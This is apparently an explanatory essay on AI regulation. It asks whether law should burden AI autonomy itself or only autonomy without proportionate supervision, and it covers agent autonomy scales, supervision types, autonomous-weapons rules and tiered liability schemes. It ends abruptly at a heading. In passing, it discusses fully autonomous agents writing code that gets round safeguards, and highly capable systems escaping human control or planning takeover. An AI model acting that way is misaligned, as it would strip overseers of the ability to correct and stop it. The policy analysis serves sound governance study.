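# Should regulation penalise AI autonomy itself, or only autonomy without proportionate supervision?

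## What autonomy, supervision and penalties mean in regulation

An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it decides and acts without a person approving each step. Much existing law assumes that a person makes each decision and can be held responsible for it, and governments differ over what should change when a machine decides instead. Some rules forbid or burden a system because it acts alone, while others let it act alone if people supervise it in proportion to the harm it could do.

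The question has become more urgent with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools or acting on outside systems. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) dates their move into daily use to 2026; a user states a goal, and the agent plans the work, visits websites, runs code and edits documents to reach it. The legal argument is older, and Chesterman's *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019) identified three separate concerns in it. Driverless cars raise the practical problem of managing risk from a new technology. Autonomous weapons raise a moral objection to letting a machine make life-and-death decisions at all. Public authorities that hand decisions about people's rights to an algorithm raise a problem of legitimacy. Better supervision can plainly reduce the risk of a crash, but it is much less clear whether it answers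 the other two concerns.

A simpler example is enough for most of the argument. A company gives an agent access to its accounts inbox, purchase records and bank. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and pays it. It could make ordinary mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice, paying a forged one, or sending a real supplier's money to an account number that a fraudster emailed in.

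### Autonomy, capability and scope of action

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, interpret this broadly: a program that needs a person to type in its inputs still has some autonomy if it generates an output that nobody exactly specified. The guidelines exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. On this reading every AI system has some autonomy, so a rule against autonomy itself would be a rule against AI, and any workable restriction has to specify a degree of autonomy or a kind of action. Chesterman uses the word more narrowly. He calls cruise control automated because the driver stays in active control, and calls a car autonomous when it can take decisions without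 the driver's input.

Capability is how well a system performs. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a small, well-defined job.

Evidence from use supports the separation but also complicates it. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, studied how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% with experience, according to a summary on a forum of the investment professionals' body CFA UK. Existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, according to the same summary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users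 gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted more often when something looked unusual. The developer and the customer therefore both influence the level of autonomy, and a regulator has to decide whose choice the rule governs.

Scope of action is what a system is able and allowed to do, such as reading files, spending money or steering a car. Feng and colleagues call it "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy with the example of an agent that runs all day unwatched but has only a calculator, which gives it high autonomy and very little scope. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, divide scope into five levels. At the lowest level, a system only reasons about the text it receives. The next levels add harmless local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then the power to make changes that people can easily undo. The top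 level covers changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments. Safin and Balta stress that who authorises an action does not affect how reversible it is.

Safin and Balta also argue that once an agent does real work, designers cannot set its autonomy and scope independently. More autonomy leaves fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake, so the agent must be limited to tasks it can do reliably alone. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run almost unattended because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that files contracts by itself faces the highest barriers.

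Some researchers combine the two ideas. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores an agent's autonomy from its code by looking at both its impact and the oversight around it. The invoice agent would presumably score lower on such a measure if the company cut its spending limit, even if people approved no more of its payments than before. This is a reasonable way to rank risk, but it doesn't suit this debate well, because a legislator worried about large losses could cap agents' spending without restricting their autonomy.

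### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user, and their five roles fit the invoice agent without much strain.

| Level | User's role | What the invoice agent does | What the clerk can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds an order or drafts a payment on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Handles some invoices while the clerk handles others | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
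| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the payment run, asking for the clerk's views along the way | Comments, pauses the run, asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it hits an obstacle or a payment that needs sign-off | Approves, refuses, supplies a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Pays everything and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the log and can press an emergency off-switch |

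The subtlest distinction is between the user as consultant and the user as approver. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with an agent asked to write a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the agent might ask what the report should look like. At level 4, where the user is an approver, it picks a format and asks for a yes or no. The user still has a say, but the agent has framed the choice, and Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged user will approve whatever it proposes.

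They are wary of level 5, where small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to stop them. They say it may suit a closed test environment, or material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse. They add that a higher level need not mean a higher risk. A level 4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval from its user is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can do so without the click. They therefore propose certificates that cap an agent's level based on tests of how it behaves with a user.

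No single scale has won general acceptance. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the DRCF, a forum of the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, also has five levels but names them after the agent's role: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. Feng and colleagues use "operator" for a person whose agent has the least autonomy on their scale, while the DRCF uses it for an agent that completes a bounded job, such as an expense claim, once someone authorises it. A rule for "level 4 agents" would therefore need to specify which scale it uses.

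### Kinds of supervision

Supervision covers any arrangement that lets people, or tools under their direction, watch, correct and stop a system. Legal texts such as the AI Act more often use the term "human oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticise such texts for not separating control from oversight. They use "control" for measures that aim to prevent failure before or during operation, and "oversight" for measures that mostly detect failures, repair the damage, or give firms a reason to avoid future failures.

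The most familiar arrangement is approval before each action, often called a human in the loop. The clerk sees every payment before releasing it. This can prevent a bad payment if the clerk understands what is on the screen and has the time and authority to refuse. Manheim and Homewood warn that otherwise it lends a "veneer" of oversight to a process that is really automatic. A company can also require approval only at some steps. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which always halt the work at a fixed point, from escalation, where the agent decides that it needs help. Escalation greatly reduces the number of approvals, but it depends on the agent recognising the limits of its competence.

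Live monitoring with power to stop, or a human on the loop, lets the agent proceed while someone watches. It works only if that person can keep up with the agent and understand what it is doing. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time, and the clerk would have much the same difficulty with an agent that settles four hundred invoices in a minute. Manheim and Homewood consider real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software close to meaningless, because even the software's developers often cannot tell what a change will do.

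Review after the fact suits reversible harm. For example, banks catch some fraud late and still reverse the transaction. When harm is irreversible, people can only use review to learn lessons and strengthen incentives, and only if the reviewer finds the error.

Limits built into the system work without anyone supervising each action. The company might cap each payment at €5,000 and allow transfers only to accounts it has already verified. Hospital infusion pumps use preset dose ranges in the same way. But these limits depend on someone foreseeing the situations that matter. If a criminal took over a verified supplier's account and sent a forged invoice for €4,900 in the supplier's name, the payment would pass both checks.

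Other software can also monitor payments, by comparing each one with the supplier's history and alerting a person when one looks odd. This may prevent a loss if the software can hold the transfer until someone reviews it, but software that checks the ledger the next morning can only detect a loss after it has happened. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that oversight prevents harm only when it is combined with some means of control. A regulation that requires "monitoring" without specifying which kind leaves firms free to choose the cheaper one.

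Supervision is proportionate when its strength rises with the system's autonomy and with the harm it could do. Token supervision exists on paper but rarely changes what the system does. Chesterman describes a case from March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car legally had a supervisor, a safety driver who sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. But the system could not alert her, and the police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television programme on a screen for the previous twenty minutes. Manheim and Homewood would make the developer or user of a system responsible for showing why its supervision is enough for the risks at hand, and they accept that no existing method of supervision is enough for some systems.

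### Forms of penalty

"Penalising" autonomy can mean more than imposing fines. The law can burden it in several ways, which differ greatly in cost.

A ban forbids the system or the use. A licensing requirement forbids it until an authority gives permission, which the authority can later withdraw. A heavier approval route leaves the product lawful but requires more evidence, or an outside assessor, before sale. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a guide to the AI Act as first adopted, AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a robot, drone or medical device counts as high-risk if the law on that product already requires third-party assessment. This classification depends on how the product is regulated, not on how autonomous the AI is.

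Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care; under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. A legislator could burden autonomous agents just by moving them from fault-based to strict liability. The last kind of penalty is a fine for missing supervision, which a company can owe before anyone suffers a loss. The AI Act sets much higher maximum fines for banned practices than for breaches of other obligations. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. INNOQ's *Article 99*, a plain-language guide to the same provision, puts the maximum for breaches of other obligations at €15 million or 3%.

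The dispute over penalising AI autonomy is about what triggers a penalty, not what form the penalty takes. Strict liability, for example, could apply to every autonomous agent, only to agents without adequate supervision, or to any clerk or machine that misdirects a payment.

### The invoice agent under three kinds of rule

An autonomy restriction bans or burdens a system because it is autonomous, however well people supervise it. For example, a rule could forbid any agent to release a payment until a person approves it. A company whose agent released a payment without approval would breach that rule even if the agent had low spending limits, a live monitor and a spotless record.

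A supervision condition permits autonomy and penalises it only where the required supervision is missing. For example, a company's AI agent may pay routine invoices alone if a person must confirm any change of bank details, a monitor can freeze transfers and someone reviews a sample every week. The company breaks the rule if it switches the monitor off, or if its reviewer signs off the weekly sample without opening it, even if every payment that week was correct.

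An outcome rule requires a particular result, such as that a company pay only genuine debts, and to the right account. A misdirected payment has the same legal consequence whether a person or a machine made it, and the company may supervise its agent as it likes. The DRCF comes close to this approach in saying that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law, though British data protection rules, which the forum also cites, require meaningful human involvement as well.

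These kinds of rule can overlap in practice. If the only supervision a legislator accepts is a person's approval of every payment, no autonomous invoice agent can comply, so the rule works as an autonomy restriction even if the legislator calls it oversight. A real supervision condition has to leave the agent at least one way to pay without approval each time. Outcome rules can also overlap with supervision conditions. If liability depends on fault, a court will ask whether the company took reasonable care, and the quality of its supervision becomes evidence.

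Governments also combine the approaches. Singapore's 2026 guidance on agents recommends limiting their autonomy and their access to tools and data, and adding checkpoints for human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the ministry MDDI, emphasises that humans remain ultimately accountable.

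### The question and four answers

Two systems can have the same capability, scope of action and potential for harm, while one needs a person's approval at each step and the other acts alone under supervision proportionate to its risk. Should the law burden the second more heavily because it acts alone?

Those who would restrict autonomy itself say yes, because they believe that acting without approval adds a danger or a wrong that supervision cannot remove. Safin and Balta cite Mitchell and colleagues (2025) for the view that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy. Others say yes only for highly capable, general systems, whose failures might be too large or too fast for anyone to correct, and would not restrict the invoice agent. Supporters of the supervision condition say no, and would penalise autonomy only where proportionate supervision is missing. Cihon, in *Chilling autonomy*,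 argues that policymakers can already use existing laws to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. Advocates of outcome rules also say no, but they would hold the company responsible for the result without making rules about autonomy or supervision. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), in which the British regulators set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, takes a somewhat similar approach.

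## The case for restricting autonomy itself

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for restricting the autonomy of AI agents. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, which also publishes software for building agents, and they do not object to agents in general. They argue that people face more risk as users cede more control, and that nobody should build the most autonomous kind of agent. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

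### Risk and the control a user gives up

Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much of their behaviour the AI model determines and how much the developers fixed in advance. Developers could build the invoice agent at any of the five levels.

| Level | What the model decides | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises an invoice; fixed code does the rest |
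| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | Sends the invoice to the "pay" queue or the "query" queue |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Looks up the order it thinks matches |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Works through the inbox using functions the company supplied |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own payment program when the supplied functions don't fit |

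Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, but this scale measures something different. An invoice agent that pays every bill without asking anyone is at the top of Feng's scale. On this scale it is a multi-step agent, one level below the top, as long as it uses only the functions it was given.

Mitchell and colleagues then collected descriptions of agents and their supposed benefits and harms from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies, news reports and research. They sorted these under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and sustainability, and asked how more autonomy affects each. They conclude that risk rises with autonomy for nine of the values, and that autonomy brings both risks and benefits for the other five. Efficiency is one of the five, because an accurate agent gets more done, but people may spend a long time tracing a chain of errors through an inaccurate agent's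 work.

They worry most about safety. Steps that are harmless individually can combine into something harmful, and an agent that uses a computer through the same screen as a person can delete files or spend money on a stored credit card without triggering any warning. Misplaced trust makes this worse, because people are more likely to believe a system's errors if it is usually right. An appendix assesses each value, including safety, at each level of autonomy. It says that a simple processor has clear boundaries and full human oversight, a router's risks are contained, and tool calls can interact in unexpected ways. It describes a multi-step agent's risks as impossible to predict or prevent, and a fully autonomous agent's potential for harm as unbounded.

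These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not counts of accidents at each level. The paper is also not entirely consistent. The main text treats the effect on equity as mixed and the risk from humanlike behaviour as rising, while the appendix has them the other way round. The general claim is still plausible, but some of the added risk comes from scope of action. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that could drain its user's bank account because it has access to the account for shopping.

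### A line at the top or a burden at every level

If risk rises steadily with autonomy, no level stands out as the place for a ban. A steady rise supports duties that grow with each level, which a supervision condition could impose. Mitchell and colleagues therefore need a separate reason to single out the top level, and they give one in their discussion of security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open a breach its developers never foresaw, and might create a process that gets round a safeguard. This is the best argument in the paper, because supervision depends on some means of control and a fully autonomous agent might be able to remove it.

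The appendix, however, makes it harder to justify banning only the top level of autonomy. If a multi-step agent's risks are impossible to predict or prevent, a ban should start with multi-step agents, including the ordinary invoice agent. Mitchell and colleagues do not go that far. They say semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the nature of human involvement. A supporter of the supervision condition could agree with that. Mitchell and colleagues even cite Cihon's work on enforcing human oversight when they call for stronger control mechanisms.

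The top level also needs a clearer definition. The paper's table puts any agent that creates and executes new code at this level, which would cover coding agents such as Claude Code. The introduction uses a narrower definition, referring to code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment would be acceptable. The narrower definition is more sensible, but it makes the ban depend on whether outside constraints hold, which is close to whether the agent is under adequate control.

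The argument therefore supports a ban on agents that can rewrite or escape their own limits. It doesn't show that the law should burden a well-supervised invoice agent more heavily than one that waits for a clerk's approval, because the paper never compares agents at the same level of autonomy under weak and strong supervision.

Mitchell and colleagues also say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, though their appendix lists some possible benefits, including the greatest possible automation and breakthroughs on climate change. They acknowledge that supporters of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, hope it will help solve problems such as hunger, but reply that people should keep some control over that too. Critics of a ban can answer that regulated autonomy would provide the benefits. Much of the gain from an agent comes from not having to wait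 for approvals, and a company would keep most of that gain if the law required only a monitor and a working off-switch. Defenders of the ban can respond that multi-step agents already provide most of the gain. That may be true for processing invoices, but it is less convincing for software development, where the job is to write and run new code.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Other arguments favour a bright line, a rule that officials can apply without weighing the circumstances of each case. One concerns irreversible harm. Regulators usually tolerate some failures because courts can award compensation and lawmakers can tighten the rules after an accident, but neither helps much if the first accident is a catastrophe.

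Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. If the computers had been able to order a nuclear strike themselves, nobody could have reversed it.

Some American lawmakers have applied this argument to nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft doesn't forbid using AI to select nuclear targets, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI more generally.

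A line this narrow is consistent with the main objection to the argument. That objection follows from Safin and Balta's point that authorising an act does not affect whether it can be reversed. An agent that can only draft letters cannot start a war, however autonomous it is, and a person can launch a missile by mistake. The argument therefore justifies requiring a human decision before certain acts, but it gives little reason to restrict autonomy where people can reverse the damage.

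### Supervision under commercial pressure

Making autonomy conditional on supervision works only as long as firms maintain the supervision. Reviewers cost money every day and find nothing wrong on most days, so a company under competitive pressure always has a reason to employ fewer of them or give them less time. The rise in automatic approvals in Anthropic's study of Claude Code suggests that users also become less vigilant.

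Governments face similar pressures. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In August 2026 the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in a joint statement that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. Supporters of a ban argue that it removes the temptation to weaken supervision gradually, because firms may not run the system at all.

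Commercial pressure also affects bans. If the law forbids an agent to release payments by itself, a company can comply with only token supervision by hiring someone to click "approve" four hundred times an hour. Firms can also lobby for exemptions. A supervision condition at least lets a regulator punish a decline in supervision directly, for example by fining a company that stopped reading its weekly samples, provided the regulator can detect the decline. The argument from commercial pressure is therefore strongest where supervision can decline unnoticed, and it also depends on how much harm good supervision prevents.

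### Enforcing a ban and enforcing a standard

A standard such as "adequate oversight" requires an official to judge each case, and a company with good lawyers can dispute each judgement. With a ban, the official only has to show that the forbidden thing exists or happened. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted before the weapons were widely used, as proof that early prohibition works. The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to be far harder to contain once armies have deployed them widely.

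American weapons policy shows the weakness of a supervision standard. Since 2012 the Defense Department has required that its weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

But a ban is hard to enforce without a clear definition of what it prohibits, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The laser precedent is also less helpful than it looks, because a laser built to blind people is a distinct device, whereas autonomy may be one setting on a weapon that can also work under direct human control. An inspector examining such a weapon after an attack might not be able to tell which setting the operator had used.

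Civilian bans would have similar problems, because firms would argue about the threshold of autonomy much as they now argue about adequate oversight. But a ban has an advantage where a breach leaves a record. The invoice company's log can show that nobody approved a payment, but it is much harder to prove from the log that a clerk approved one without reading it.

### Decisions that a person should make

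The moral argument is that a person should make certain decisions, whatever a machine's error rate. It would therefore still apply if machines became reliable enough to greatly weaken the earlier arguments.

Supporters of restricting autonomy itself apply their argument most often to killing. In a joint statement, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, killing someone requires a human being who considers that life and could decide to spare it, however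 accurate the weapon's sensors are. Chesterman's concern about legitimacy has a similar basis. When a public authority decides about someone's rights, citizens may reasonably expect an official to make the decision and answer for it.

The obvious objection is that if an autonomous weapon killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, requiring a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths. Riesen argued in favour of autonomous weapons in *The moral case for the development and use of autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an article cited in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. The ICRC disputes the factual premise, saying that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare, while the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. That is a fair reason for scepticism but not a conclusive one, because the destruction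 in a war also depends on how much force commanders choose to use. The ICRC's reply also makes the case for restriction depend on results, which the moral argument was supposed to avoid.

Some supporters rely instead on accountability, as in the headline quotation ‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’ (Stanciuc, 2026). However, the law can hold the commander who deployed the machine accountable, and the Senate draft would require weapons that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility". This answers the worry that nobody will be punished, but not the worry about reducing a person to data.

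The moral argument is convincing only for a narrow range of decisions. Few people would say a supplier has a right to have a human pay its invoice. Even for decisions within that range, the argument requires more than a person pressing an approval button. An officer who approves a strike after looking at a screen for two seconds has barely considered the person who will die, so a rule based on this argument has to specify what counts as a human decision.

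### The Red Cross proposal and the Pentagon directive

Advocates of restriction have done their most detailed work on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's proposal is milder than the language of red lines suggests. It would ban only autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose operators cannot foresee the outcome of using force. Armies could use other autonomous weapons within limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

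In the United States, the Department of Defense's internal directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bans no category of autonomous weapon, but most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission or intended targets requires new approvals. The weapon must also work as expected in realistic tests against adaptive enemies. If it cannot complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators must have an interface that they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions off.

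The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior approvals. It also exempts certain defensive systems that an operator supervises and that fire only at objects, such as missiles arriving too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle one at a time. The two schemes would treat typical weapons as follows.

| Weapon | ICRC proposal | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks people by itself | Banned | Allowed after both rounds of senior approval |
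| Weapon whose operator cannot foresee what it will strike | Banned | No explicit ban, but it should fail the required tests |
| Drone that hunts for radar stations by itself | Allowed within limits on area, duration and scale | Allowed after both rounds of senior approval |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while an operator watches | Allowed within similar limits | Allowed without the senior approvals |

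Both schemes combine different kinds of rule. The directive mainly requires supervision, but it also burdens autonomy itself, since an autonomous weapon generally needs senior approvals that a semi-autonomous one does not. The ICRC's plan restricts autonomy itself by banning autonomous weapons that choose people as targets, and relies mostly on limits to scope of action for the rest. The two schemes disagree most clearly over the weapons the ICRC would ban, because the directive allows them to be approved. Both would let the ship's gun fire without a person approving each shot, because a crew that had to wait for approval might die.

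Critics say the directive leaves too much open. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department had revised it without clarifying "appropriate levels of human judgment". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police and border agencies.

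The Senate committee's draft would put the phrase into law and explain it in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data, and the military would keep records of how it selected its targets. The department would also track failures and near misses in a central repository. These requirements are much easier to check than "appropriate" judgement, which suggests that some of the vagueness comes from poor drafting rather than from supervision conditions themselves.

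### The UN talks after the November 2026 review conference

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Members will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after it has been drafted.

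Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and it used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to continue informally. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that two EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Several countries that wanted binding rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

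Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later, ICRC president Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026).

The result shows a practical weakness in the case for a ban. Supporters say a ban works best before a weapon spreads, but the states developing autonomous weapons can use the consensus rule to delay a ban while they continue their work. The Pentagon is already preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command two months after Defense Secretary Pete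 Hegseth proposed it.

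## The case for restricting autonomy only in highly capable, general systems

Some advocates of strict rules do not object to autonomy in most systems. They argue that it becomes dangerous when combined with other properties, and that the law should reserve its heaviest burdens for systems that combine them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme of this kind. Anthony Aguirre is a cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

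### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but Aguirre reads the three letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, including tasks nobody trained it for. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, roughly what Feng and colleagues call capability. Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems high in all three.

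One argument for this approach is that a system lacking autonomy, high capability or generality is missing something it would need to escape human control. A system without autonomy has to wait for a person to carry out the next step, a weak one makes mistakes that people can catch, and a narrow one lacks the necessary skills. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a narrow system with no expertise in persuasion or hacking cannot escape control by itself, even if it outperforms every human in its own field. The paper also predicts that any plan for taking control of humanity would be complex and slow, which makes systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous.

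The argument concerns loss of control, so it doesn't cover every serious harm. A drone that hunts people is narrow, so the moral objection to it needs a separate argument. Aguirre himself would apply extra scrutiny to an expert virology system even if it were narrow and never acted alone, presumably because a person could misuse its knowledge.

### Strict liability, safe harbours and tiers

Under Aguirre's scheme, the law would treat creating or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as "abnormally dangerous", much as American law treats explosives. Developers would face strict liability for any harm. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole loss from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost. He argues that victims would struggle to prove fault, because many companies contribute to such a system and nobody fully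 understands how it works. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it caused harm.

A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a safe harbour, a set of conditions that spares a firm the heavier rule. It would have to show that its system met at least one of these descriptions:

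- small, with computing power at least ten times below the legal caps
- weak, or roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks
- narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks for which the developer specifically designed and trained it
- passive, or very limited in its ability to act without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification"
- controllable, on the strength of a proof or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm

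Credible estimates of computing power are enough for the first. For the others, the developer would usually prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A government agency, or an auditor accredited by the agency, would have to approve it.

Regulation would follow in five tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
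|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
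| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

The caps in tier 4 do not depend on autonomy. A model above them would be illegal even if it only answered questions, and no safety case could make it legal.

Autonomy counts even in the lower tiers, and good supervision does not cancel it. Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily be made capable of doing so. Hiring a supervisor would not change what the system can do, so it would stay in the same tier. The tiers therefore burden autonomy itself to some extent at every level of capability, although the burden is light at the lowest levels.

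### A car, an assistant and a question-answering system

A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so Aguirre would leave it under the substantial regulation it already faces, without enhanced liability. Under his tiers, however, better driving could increase the evidence its maker must give the regulator. He defines strong intelligence as matching human experts at the tasks a system does best, so a car that drove as well as a professional would be strong in both autonomy and intelligence and would move up from tier 1 to tier 2.

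The second case is a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but limited in ability. Its developer could claim the safe harbour for weak systems and would be liable only for negligence. Perhaps few assistants still qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the tiers, already rated OpenAI's o3 model as strong in generality and intelligence. An assistant that ran unattended on a model as good as o3 would also be autonomous, so it would have all three properties.

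The invoice agent could have the same problem. Its job is narrow, but the safe harbour for narrowness requires a system to be trained specifically for a limited set of tasks, and a company that builds its agent on a general-purpose model may not be able to show that. It might have to rely on controllability instead, arguing that the spending cap and the list of verified accounts keep the expected harm negligible. A scheme aimed at superhuman machines could therefore cover ordinary office software unless regulators assessed the finished product separately from the model inside it.

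The third case is a powerful general system that only answers questions. Aguirre would give it a safe harbour because it is passive, and it would fall into tier 2. This treatment is reasonable only if the system stays passive.

### Keeping a capable system passive

A short program can be enough to turn a question-answering system into an agent. The program prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, returns the result to the model and repeats. A clerk who had used a model for advice on invoices could connect such a program to the company's bank account, and the same model would then be paying the invoices.

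Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to be poor at planning, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either method would make the system less useful. The second, for example, would prevent it from advising a user on which invoice to pay first.

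Aguirre's definition also makes it harder to claim that a system is passive. The Future of Life Institute version, published a month earlier, depended only on whether a system could act without significant oversight. Aguirre added the words "or can easily be made to perform". This closes an obvious loophole, but it could also put many powerful question-answering systems in tier 3.

The answer depends partly on who runs the model. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run it inside a program of this sort. Aguirre says regulators should assume people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can do more, such as block customers whose requests look like an automated loop. But the model would then be passive only because the company supervises its customers, so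 a regulator would have to judge how good that supervision is.

People can also carry out a system's plans without any extra software. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that AI agents are already persuading people to take actions with real-world consequences. A clerk who makes every payment a model recommends provides only token supervision, even though the model remains formally passive.

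### The Sanders–Casar bill

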